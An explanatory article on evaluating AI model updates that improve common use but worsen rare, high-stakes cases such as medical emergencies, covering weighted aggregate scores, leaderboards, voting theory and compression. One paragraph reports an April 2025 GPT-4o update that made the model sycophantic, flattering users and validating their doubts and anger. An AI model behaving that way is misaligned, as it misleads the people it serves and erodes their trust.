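# Judging whether a changed AI model is better when it gains in common situations and loses in rare ones

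## The decision and the terms it needs

A general-purpose AI model is a single trained system that people use for many different tasks. The best-known examples are large language models, which take in text and produce text, and power assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. In a single day, the same model may help with a cover letter, debug a program and answer someone who has chest pain. Developers often change these models by training them further, adjusting their instructions or replacing them with a successor. Each time, someone has to decide whether the proposed new version is better than the old one.

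The decision is difficult when the new version does better in some situations and worse in others. OpenAI faced this in August 2026 when it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with two models, the more capable of which was an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the release, Sol scored 55.0 out of 100 on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, up from 51.4 for the old model. It also made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on three sets of difficult prompts. But in simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so violations tripled. OpenAI had made those conversations deliberately hard, and their error rates do not describe ordinary traffic. An online trial showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI released the model.

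Such a verdict can also depend on which old version the new model is compared with. The 96.7% score is from a June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. The original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 83.9% on the same test, which GPT-5.6 Sol beat. Similarly, OpenAI found GPT-5.1 Instant slightly worse on mental health than the October 2025 version of its predecessor but better than the August version. The sensible baseline is usually the version people would keep if the developer rejected the change, because that is what they stand to lose.

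### Scenarios, frequencies and stakes

A scenario is a kind of situation in which people use the model, such as everyday questions or medical emergencies. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) defines the term more tightly for its large test suite, as a combination of a task, a domain and a language, such as answering questions about news in English. The looser sense is enough for most decisions, provided everyone remembers that a person chose the boundaries and could have counted health as one scenario or twenty.

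An item is one test question or task. The success rate in a scenario is the share of requests that the model handles acceptably, and a test can only estimate it. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. A decision about a new version nearly always concerns generalized accuracy.

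Frequency is the share of real use that falls in a scenario. Some real figures exist for health. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that health care makes up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 ChatGPT users in four countries, and health's share ranged from 5.4% of conversations in Pakistan to 11.6% in Brazil. The two sources are not directly comparable because one counts messages and the other counts conversations, and neither gives a separate figure for emergencies.

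The stakes of a scenario are how much harm a failure there does, compared with an ordinary failure. A wrong release date for a film wastes a minute of somebody's time. Telling a patient with failing lungs to see a doctor tomorrow may lead to their death. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harm can differ even between two errors about the same patient. Advice that isn't urgent enough can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, while advice that is too urgent mainly adds to the load on clinics. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, written cases and checked how urgently it told the patient to seek care. It chose the right level of urgency in 93.0% of semi-urgent cases and 48.4% of emergencies.

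The 48.4% figure for emergencies comes from 64 responses to four case descriptions, which covered only asthma and a complication of diabetes. The tool never recommended too little urgency for four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to the study, also argues that the test's forced choice among four lettered answers contributed to the failures. The figure is therefore a poor guide to emergencies in general, but it does make it plausible that a model can handle moderate cases well and do much worse where errors do the most harm.

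### A worked example

Suppose a model is used in three scenarios: everyday questions, specialist questions (in contract law or chemistry, for example) and medical emergencies. All the numbers below are invented, and the success rates are assumed to have no measurement error.

| Scenario | Frequency | Old version succeeds | New version succeeds | Requests per million | Change in successes per million |
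|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 95% | 90% | 92% | 950,000 | +19,000 |
| Specialist questions | 4.9% | 80% | 80% | 49,000 | 0 |
| Medical emergencies | 0.1% | 95% | 60% | 1,000 | −350 |
| All requests | 100% | 89.5% | 91.4% | 1,000,000 | +18,650 |

Of every million requests, 1,000 are emergencies. The old version failed in 50 of them and the new version fails in 400, eight times as many. But the new version also gives good answers to 19,000 more everyday questions, so overall success rises by almost two percentage points.

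The bottom row is an aggregate score, meaning one number that combines results over many items or scenarios. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey of work on AI agents, describes the commonest recipe: take the success rate in each category and compute a weighted average. A weight is how much a scenario or item counts in the score. If the weights add up to 1, then with *w* for a scenario's weight and *p* for its success rate,

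score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Writing Δ*p* for the new success rate minus the old one, it follows that

change in score = *w*₁Δ*p*₁ + *w*₂Δ*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙΔ*p*ₙ

With the frequencies as weights, the old version scores 0.95 × 90 + 0.049 × 80 + 0.001 × 95 = 89.515%, and the new version scores 91.38%. The change is 0.95 × 2 + 0.049 × 0 + 0.001 × (−35) = 1.9 − 0.035 = 1.865 points. The 35-point loss in emergencies lowers the total by only 0.035 points. Even if the new version failed in every emergency, it would still score 91.3%.

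The weights in the formula don't have to be frequencies. The survey of agents mentions that some testers set them by the number of samples in each category and others by importance or difficulty. Benchmarks have weights even when nobody chose them deliberately, because some topics have more questions than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of a well-known measure of AI progress, explains that choosing weights amounts to choosing which distribution of problems to average over. Frequencies are the right weights for estimating what share of requests will succeed, but they leave out the stakes, because every failure counts the same, whether the request is about a film or a failing lung. Accounting for the stakes requires the break-even ratio, which is how many times worse a rare failure must be than an ordinary one for the gains and losses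 to cancel.

The formula for the change also assumes that both versions face the same mix of requests, which is often untrue of real logs. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of how people's use of the assistant evolved, found that conversations with GPT-4o were 52% less likely to concern programming and 33% more likely to concern health than conversations with GPT-3.5. Comparing last year's logged success rate under the old version with this year's under the new one therefore combines the effect of the new model with the effect of the new mix. The difference between the logged rates is the sum of each old weight times Δ*p*, plus the sum of each change in weight times the new success rate. Only the first sum reflects the change of model, and giving both versions the same requests isolates it.

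### What "better" can mean

People who call a new version better may mean that it is better for a stated use, in every scenario, or in general. These claims need different evidence, and in the worked example the conclusions about them differ.

A claim about a stated use is the easiest to test, provided the use really is stated. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a benchmark result can support an inference to particular cases under particular conditions, but never a verdict on a system in the abstract. Reynolds asks for a description that specifies the object under test, the population of cases, the operating conditions, the outcome and the period. Even when every failure counts equally, the correct verdict on the new version depends on the use. It is better by 1.865 points for the service in the table. It is worse for a symptom-checking service built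 on the same model, where 10% of requests are emergencies and the rest are everyday questions, because the change there is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 35 = −1.7 points. A law firm that asks only specialist questions would see no difference.

Being better in every scenario is a much stronger claim. It usually means dominance, where the new version is at least as good in every respect compared and better in at least one. If the new version dominates, nobody needs to agree on weights, because gains without losses add up to a gain under any set of positive weights. In the example, neither version dominates, because the new one is worse on emergencies and the old one is worse on everyday questions.

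Whether dominance holds also depends on how finely the scenarios are divided. A two-point gain on everyday questions could include a steep loss on questions in Swahili. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), a paper on certifying what an update has changed, reports edits that looked local on average but completely rewrote the model's behaviour on one group of cases. In engineering, a regression is a loss of performance introduced by an update, and it can affect a whole scenario or one item. A negative flip is an item that the old version answered correctly and the new version answers wrongly.

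Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied such flips in image classifiers. They give the example of photo software whose new release makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels pictures it used to get right. Every pair of classifiers they compared showed some negative flips, even when the new model was far more accurate. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) applies the same definition to language models. Dominance on every individual item is therefore almost unattainable, so the claim is useful only for scenarios of a reasonable size.

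People who say a version is better in general specify neither a use nor any weights. Sometimes they loosely mean dominance. More often they have a set of weights in mind, or have unknowingly adopted someone else's. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) illustrates the effect of weights with a proposed score for artificial general intelligence, built from ten abilities. A hypothetical model that is strong in reasoning and memory but weak in speed and hearing scores 68% when all ten count equally. With the same abilities, it scores between 71% and 76% when the central ones count for more.

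A model can also improve overall without improving in a particular scenario. In the conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, the share of health conversations with a high-risk answer rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, though few people would deny that GPT-5.1 is the better model overall. The share then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. An AI model did the grading. The data cannot fully separate the effect of each model from that of the period in which people used it, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella do not claim to know the cause. Their result is still a good reason to look at the health row directly instead of inferring it from a general impression.

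### Why a general-purpose model makes the question harder

The owner of a machine that sorts apples into sound and bruised can list its cases, including the rare ones, and count them. The owner can also put a price on each kind of error, even if the two prices are very different, and use the same calculation to judge every later version. Nobody can finish such a list for a general-purpose model. Liang and colleagues, who tried to cover the uses of language models as broadly as they could, say that no evaluation can consider all the scenarios, and they recommend naming the important ones that are missing.

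New uses also appear after release. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the people who approved the update had no test results on it to consider.

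Even with a complete table, people would disagree about the weights. A developer who serves everybody sees 18,650 extra successes in a million requests, while somebody who uses the model once, in an emergency, sees the chance of a good answer drop from 95% to 60%. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tried to measure how far individual users depart from the average. They ranked models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two models. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the overall ranking and 0 means no relation to it, users averaged 0.43 by one standard rating method and 0.04 by another. Some of them had cast as few as 25 votes, in a pool of 20 models, so much of the divergence may be noise. The wide gap between two methods applied to the same votes also suggests this. The study supports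 the view that users want different things from a model, but it doesn't establish how much they differ.

The knowledge needed for the decision is also scattered. Developers can run both versions on any test they like, but the hospital or law firm that builds a product on the model knows what mix of requests it gets and how much harm failures do there. Reynolds notes that no single party observes the whole path from a test score to its consequences. Still, a developer who ships one version to everyone has to choose one way to weigh the gains against the losses, and applies it to many people who would have chosen another.

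## Reading an aggregate benchmark score

People usually first learn about a new model version from a single published number, such as an index score or a leaderboard rank. Every such number depends on weights, whether or not anybody chose them. In the worked example, the weights alone determine which version scores higher.

| Weighting | Everyday questions | Specialist questions | Medical emergencies | Old version scores | New version scores |
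|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By use | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 89.5% | 91.4% |
| Equal for each scenario | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 88.3% | 77.3% |
| Test without emergencies | 50% | 50% | 0% | 85.0% | 86.0% |

All three rows use the same success rates. Equal weights turn the new version's win of almost two points into a loss of eleven, because a third of the score then depends on a scenario that makes up a thousandth of use. The new version wins in both the top and bottom rows, but the bottom row is much weaker evidence. Nobody tested the emergencies there, so the new version could fail all of them and still score 86%.

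Both versions score the same on specialist questions, so the winner depends only on the relative weights of everyday and emergency questions. The new version gains 2 points on everyday questions and loses 35 on emergency questions, so it scores higher overall only if everyday questions weigh more than 17.5 times as much as emergency questions.

### Averages over questions

The simplest benchmark score is the share of all items that a model gets right. Every item counts equally, so a topic's weight is its share of the items. Suppose a test contains 600 everyday questions, and the new version gets an average of 12 more right than the old one. If the test also contains 34 emergencies, the new version gets an average of 11.9 fewer of those right and scores higher overall. With 35 emergencies, it gets an average of 12.25 fewer right and scores lower overall. Whoever assembled the test probably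 did not consider that the number of emergencies could determine which version scores higher.

Real tests with the same purpose differ by much more than one question. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labelled the questions in 54 benchmarks by subject, using a classifier that is about 87% accurate. Chatbot Arena, MixEval and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects) are all used to measure general ability, but humanities and social science make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena and more than half of both MixEval and MMLU. The Korean counterpart of MMLU is 76.1% science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so a model that looks weaker in Korean than in English may instead be weaker at science.

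The mix of subjects in a benchmark can change which model scores higher, because models have different strengths. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared 15 models with downloadable weights and found that 29.5% of the pairs ranked in opposite orders on science questions and on art and sports questions. Pairs with similar overall accuracy differed by a median of 1.24 points overall, but typically by 4.70 points within a subject.

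Changing the weights in an aggregate score rarely changes the overall ranking of models much. *FlavourBench* (2026), a culinary test for language models, tried 696 moderate changes to the weights of its task families. The rank correlation with the equally weighted ranking never fell below 0.980 (1 would mean an identical order), though first place could switch between Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Weights matter most when models have similar scores, as an old version and its successor usually do.

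Equal weights are also a judgement about value. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, point out that a plain average implicitly makes every item equally valuable, and they ask which weights would be best if AI companies direct their work towards the score. For a single item, their answer is

best weight = *w* × *x* / (*x* + *rs*)

where *w* is the item's value to society, *x* is how cheaply a company can improve on it, *s* is the noise in the result and *r* is the company's aversion to risk. With no noise, the best weight is simply the value. Haupt and colleagues then audited a standard set of tests, using the wishes of 1,500 workers as the measure of value, and found that none of the mathematics benchmarks was among the best items by that measure. They acknowledge that workers' wishes leave out consumers, students and safety.

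The discount for noise would reduce the weight of a rare scenario, such as an emergency, that has few test items. That makes sense for a score used to guide future investment, because companies may avoid work whose benefits are hard to predict. But when the score is used to judge a version that already exists, noisy results on emergencies are a reason to test more rather than to give emergencies less weight.

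### Averages over tasks

Many leaderboards score each task separately and then average the task scores. A task with 10,000 questions then counts no more than one with 100, but the choice of tasks determines the weights. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) describes a leaderboard that takes the plain mean of five tests, covering knowledge, graduate-level reasoning, instruction following, dialogue and competition mathematics. The reasoning test has 448 questions and the knowledge test has 1,000, so each reasoning question counts more than twice as much as each knowledge question.

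Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first on Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* with a mean score of 0.679, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. It came first mainly because of its mathematics score, and other models led on the remaining four tests. A reader with no interest in olympiad problems would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the overall ranking. HELM entered maintenance mode in June 2026, but taking the plain mean over tasks remains common.

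The testing firm Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand and publishes them in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Version 5.0.1 of the index gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and divides those shares among nine evaluations. Readers can work out the weight of a single item from the published table. CritPt, a set of 40 hard science problems, carries 10% of the index, or 0.25% per problem. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions and carries 15%, or 0.005% per question. One CritPt problem therefore counts as much as 50 AA-Omniscience questions.

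The same table shows which tests have no weight. Artificial Analysis runs HealthBench, the test of health conversations, but reports it separately and leaves it out of the index. A new version could therefore do much worse on HealthBench without directly affecting its index score. This case is close to the bottom row of the table above. Leaving HealthBench out is reasonable for an index of general intelligence, and the firm warns that the index may not apply directly to every use.

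Category scores show some of the variation that the total leaves out. The machine-learning writer Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. The total can also change even if the model stays the same. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that do its grading, and scores rose slightly. Comparing an old and a new version of a model is only fair if both scores come from the same edition of the index.

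The weights in an aggregate score can depend on the results. SWE-fficiency, a coding benchmark that measures how much faster a model makes existing software, combines the results of 498 tasks using a harmonic mean, an average in which very low values count most. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) calculated that each submission's ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task carried 33.6%. Penalising near-total failures is defensible, but a reader who sees "498 tasks" is unlikely to realise that a few of them largely determine the score.

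### Win rates and Arrow's theorem

Some leaderboards use only the order of the models on each task. For example, the mean win rate is the share of rival models that a model beats on a task, averaged over the tasks. This avoids adding up scores on different scales, but it discards the size of every gain and loss.

Suppose a leaderboard lists only the two versions from the worked example. Each wins one scenario and they tie on specialist questions, so if a tie counts as half a win, both have a win rate of 50%, even though the new version loses 35 points in emergencies and gains only 2 on everyday questions. Adding a third model that also ties on specialist questions can put either version ahead. If the third model succeeds on 91% of everyday questions and in 50% of emergencies, the new version leads the old one by 67% to 50%. If it succeeds on 85% and 70% instead, the old version leads by 67%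 to 50%. Xu and colleagues abandoned the mean win rate partly because it depends on which models are compared, and partly because tiny differences in score can reverse ranks.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect this to a theorem about elections by the economist Kenneth Arrow. They treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. For benchmarks that combine only rankings, with at least three tasks and three models, the theorem rules out any method that meets all of these conditions:

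- No single task always decides the overall order.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- The method produces an overall ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.

Win rates break the third condition, which Arrow called independence of irrelevant alternatives. A simple way to satisfy it is to compare models in pairs and prefer the one that does better on most tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) confirms that the result of such a comparison stays the same when other models join or leave the list. But suppose three models rank A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. These results form a cycle, so no overall ranking agrees with all of them. Win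 rates avoid the cycle by using each model's position in the whole list, which is why a third model can affect the order of the first two.

The theorem matters less for a decision about an update than for a leaderboard. With only an old and a new version, a majority vote across tasks cannot produce a cycle, although it still doesn't measure how large or serious the losses are. The theorem also doesn't apply to averages of scores, but Zhang and Hardt note that a task with widely spread scores can dominate the average even when every task has the same official weight.

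Zhang and Hardt measured two quantities to find out how unstable real benchmarks are. Diversity is how much the order of the models differs between tasks, from 0 for identical orders to 1 for random orders. Sensitivity is how far the overall ranking can move under changes that should not matter. To measure sensitivity in benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random labels. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without altering their order, so in effect it lowers the task's weight. For benchmarks that use win rates, they added weaker models to the list.

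Rankings on more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 or 0.77 across seven benchmarks that average scores, and 0.61 or 0.50 across eleven that use win rates, depending on how movement in the ranking was measured. OpenLLM, a varied collection of tests, had a diversity of 0.82, and a model could move by as much as 86% of the length of the ranking. SuperGLUE, whose language tasks resemble one another, had a diversity of 0.13, and the largest move was 33%.

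These are worst cases, because an algorithm searched for the most disruptive changes and could randomise nearly all of a task's labels. The charts also include artificial benchmarks at both extremes, which probably strengthens the correlations. The moderate reweightings in *FlavourBench* changed the ranking far less. Still, a test that covers both everyday questions and emergencies is useful because models can rank differently on the two, and when they do, the overall order will depend on the weights. Dropping the emergencies would make the ranking more stable but less informative.

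### When rankings can be combined consistently

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Arrow* that Arrow's last condition is too strict. Real rankings don't come in every possible combination, and for some restricted patterns, majority voting on each pair meets all the other conditions.

They study three such patterns. In the first, the models fit along one line, for example from small to large, and each ranking orders them by their distance from some point on that line, closest first. In the second, any set of models splits into two groups so that each ranking puts one group entirely above the other. In the third, no two rankings disagree about more than one pair of models. The first two patterns also require an odd number of rankings.

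Gordienko and colleagues use measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length on one dataset as voters, whereas Zhang and Hardt use tasks. They tested many combinations of models and measures on the 57 subjects of MMLU. The majority vote gave a consistent order in 93.65% of 198,702 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

Much of that success comes from overlap between the measures, since four of the six were versions of accuracy. With three accuracy measures, the vote was consistent every time. With one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures, it was consistent in 80.84% of cases, and a search found circles in 51 of the 57 subjects. On OpenML, another collection of datasets, only 40 of 80 gave a consistent ranking, though on a further 21 one model beat all the others. Aggregation can therefore be consistent, and often is, but it is least reliable when the criteria conflict,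 as they do when an update brings both gains and losses.

Even a consistent ranking may favour the wrong kind of model for a particular purpose. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, examined TabArena, a leaderboard of 27 models that make predictions from tables of data, tested on 51 datasets. They added imaginary models to see how the leaderboard's five overall measures would rank them. One that came sixth on every dataset ranked first by average rank and by Elo, a rating system from chess, because no real model was so consistent. Another, which came first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest, missed the top ten on four of the five measures.

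The aggregates here penalise failures heavily, but in the worked example, losing the emergencies would barely lower a score weighted by use. This is partly because every TabArena dataset has more weight than the emergencies do. Tschalzev and colleagues also found that most of the measures penalise failures more strongly than they reward isolated successes. Averages hide failures only when those failures have little weight.

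TabArena's measures do hide exceptional strength on individual datasets. Tschalzev and colleagues call a model irreplaceable on a dataset if it is significantly better than every other model there. Nine of the 27 models were irreplaceable on at least one dataset, including some with mediocre overall rankings. RealMLP, which led the leaderboard when it was first published, was not irreplaceable on any dataset and reached the top group on only two. These counts are approximate, because the researchers treat two models as equal whenever a test finds no significant difference, and a test with little data can miss a real difference. After an update, the old version may still be the best available model for a particular job, even if its overall score is lower.

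### Ratings from head-to-head votes

LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, turns visitors' votes between two answers to their own prompts into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model *x* a single quality score *θ*ₓ and assumes that

probability that *x* beats *y* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ₓ − *θ*ᵧ))

Here a scenario's weight depends on how often visitors bring it to the site, and a vote records which answer someone preferred but not how much was at stake. Suppose the prompts matched the frequencies in the worked example, and voters preferred a successful answer to a failed one and otherwise chose at random. The new version would win 50.93% of the votes. If no emergencies ever came up, it would win 50.95%, so nobody could detect the effect of the emergencies in the rating.

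Votes can also hide disagreement between groups of users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical populations who choose among six models. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from *a* to *f* and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. In the second, tastes vary, but everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. When any two models are compared, the votes split the same way in both populations, so both produce the same leaderboard, with *a*, *b* and *c* at the top, even though 40% of the first population rank those three last.

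Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule for avoiding this. When a list contains the top *k* models, no more than about 1 in *k* users should prefer any one excluded model to every model on the list. In the first population, the top three models break the rule because 40% of users prefer *f* to all of them. Experiments based partly on LMArena data show that the standard ratings can also produce lists that break it. But the rule protects only large groups. People in a medical emergency would make up less than a hundredth of the voters, so it would not protect them even if the list had 100 models.

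### Indices with a single ability number

Benchmarks stop being useful once most models score near the top, so anyone tracking progress over several years has to link old tests to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, does this for 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In introducing the approach, Epoch AI stated its main assumption plainly: each model has one number for its capability, much as a chess player has a rating. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

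expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

A benchmark's difficulty and slope are the same for every model, so *C* is the only term in the formula that can change when a new version replaces an old one. Epoch AI assumes a distribution for the slopes that allows only positive values. When *C* rises or falls, the expected score on every benchmark therefore moves in the same direction as *C*, though the size of the change can differ between benchmarks.

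The worked example shows the consequence if each scenario is treated as a benchmark. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α*(*C* − *D*)

where *p* is the expected score. The change in the left-hand side between versions must equal *α* times the change in *C*. For everyday questions, going from 90% to 92% changes it by +0.245, so *C* must have risen. For emergencies, going from 95% to 60% changes it by −2.54, so *C* must have fallen. Specialist questions require *C* to have stayed the same. No value of *C* fits all three. The statistical procedure will settle on a compromise and attribute the rest to noise, so the new version may simply appear a little more or less capable than the old one.

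Analysts can apply the same method to individual questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing, to give every item its own difficulty *b* and its own slope *a*. The weights follow from the mathematics. The most likely ability *θ* is the one for which

sum of *a* × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) = sum of *a* × (predicted chance of being right at *θ*)

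so each correct answer counts in proportion to the item's slope. An item has a steep slope if models that do well on the rest of the test tend to get it right and others tend to get it wrong. Suppose success on an emergency question has little to do with general ability. It will then have a shallow slope and almost no influence on the score, however much harm a wrong answer would do. These weights reflect how informative an item is about general ability, which is a sensible aim, but it has nothing to do with stakes. Epoch AI's *FAQ* similarly explains that its index gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more signal, and that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field.

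A single number can still summarise the differences among models well. Sharma and Nadela (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed 29 models on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of right and wrong answers. A simulation showed that the analysis would have detected clearly separate abilities in different subjects, though not small differences. But the test was least precise for the strongest models, which are the most likely candidates for release.

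That result concerns academic questions and a broad range of models. It does not show that a change to one model will move all its abilities together. A one-number analysis cannot test this by itself because, as *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out, a statistical model that assigns each test-taker one ability cannot reveal whether that ability is a mixture of separate skills. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics. Those could reveal an update that helps one and harms the other, but not a loss confined to one kind of programming.

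### What aggregates are good for

Aggregate scores work well for finding a dependable default model among many candidates, which Tschalzev and colleagues accept as their proper use. They are also reasonable for tracking progress over the years and for quickly detecting a seriously damaged version, since a large drop across a broad set of tests is hard to dismiss. If each situation is weighted by how often it occurs in real use, they also estimate the overall success rate.

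When an update brings both gains and losses, the component scores are more useful than the total. Readers can apply their own weights to them and see how far the weights must move before the other version wins. In the worked example, the winner changes at a weight ratio of 17.5 to 1. The ratio in use is 950 to 1, so no plausible error in the frequencies would change which version has the higher overall success rate. An argument for keeping the old version therefore has to rest on the stakes. Reweighting can't account for scenarios that the test leaves out, because they have no scores.

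## Knowing which modifications tend to lose rare cases

Nobody can test every scenario before a release, so it helps to know where each kind of change tends to make a model worse. Rare cases are often among the losses, but researchers use "rare" in several senses. Medical emergencies are rare in that they make up a tiny share of requests. A fact can be rare in the training data even if people often ask about it, and a correct solution can be rare among the answers a model generates to one problem. Other losses occur in common scenarios that the developer neglected.

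### Why rare cases are cheap to lose

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average error on a large set of examples. If *f* is a scenario's share of those examples and *e* is the average error there, then

average error = *f*₁*e*₁ + *f*₂*e*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*e*ₙ

This has the same form as the aggregate score, with shares of the training data as weights.

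In the worked example, suppose the training data has the same mix as real use and error is the failure rate. If the new version failed every emergency that the old version handled, the average error would rise by 0.001 × 95 = 0.095 percentage points. Raising success on everyday questions from 90% to 90.1% would lower it by 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 points, which would fully offset that loss. Real training uses a smoother measure of error, and developers can add extra examples of emergencies, but a scenario with a small share of the data still has little influence on the result.

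Low influence causes a loss only when capacity runs short, since a model with room to spare could learn everything. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimated that well-trained models store about two bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training, but only about one bit when it appears 100 times. At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 14 billion bits.

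*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares an ideally trained model to someone packing a knapsack of fixed size. Capacity goes first to the patterns with the highest value for the space they take up, where value is a pattern's frequency times the error it removes. If a body of facts makes up too small a share of the data, or the model is too small, the model does not learn those facts. In this analysis, learning them depends on a threshold, so a modest cut in capacity or in a topic's share of the data can cause an abrupt loss.

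Many facts are at risk in this way. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that knowledge in web text follows a steep power law, with most of it appearing infrequently. But a rare pattern can survive if it takes little capacity or overlaps with common ones. Advice about chest pain, for instance, uses the same language and much of the same medical knowledge as answers to ordinary health questions.

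### Compression

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, and pruning sets some parameters to zero. Both reduce capacity, so the knapsack argument applies to them most directly.

In the classic experiment on uneven losses, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*) trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing half of the parameters lowered average accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy on 170 classes shifted significantly relative to the average. Removing 90% of the parameters lowered average accuracy by four points and shifted 637 classes. Some classes gained, but the typical loss was far larger than the typical gain. Testing 1,000 classes at the 5% level can produce about 50 false alarms,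 so some of the 170 shifts may not be real, but chance cannot explain most of them.

The unusual cases were individual pictures rather than rare classes, since ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size. Hooker and colleagues found that even the unpruned classifiers were right on only about 40% of the pictures whose most frequent predicted label changed after pruning. In a study with 85 participants, 44% of these pictures required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other pictures. The participants also judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected pictures, so faulty labels probably account for some of the apparent damage.

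Compression can also change many answers while barely changing the average. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization schemes on language models. Accuracy on seven tasks moved by no more than two points, yet up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changes in each direction were about equally common, so they largely cancelled out.

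This balance is surprising, because random damage should spoil more right answers than it fixes wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's top two options. On MMLU, the margin of Llama 2 70B averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Wrong answers therefore changed more easily: one 4-bit scheme altered 13.2% of them but only 5.0% of the right ones. Some of the altered wrong answers became correct.

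Counting changed answers requires running both versions on the same items. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) used 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models to look for a statistic that predicts how much has changed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two versions' probabilities. Felicio found that the share of positions where the most likely token changed nearly equaled the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average total variation of 2% therefore means that the most likely token changed at roughly 2% of positions.

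Total variation is a convenient measure of how far a new version has moved from the old one, but it doesn't show where the changes are. Two compressed copies could have the same total variation from the original even if one differs mainly in punctuation and the other in medical advice.

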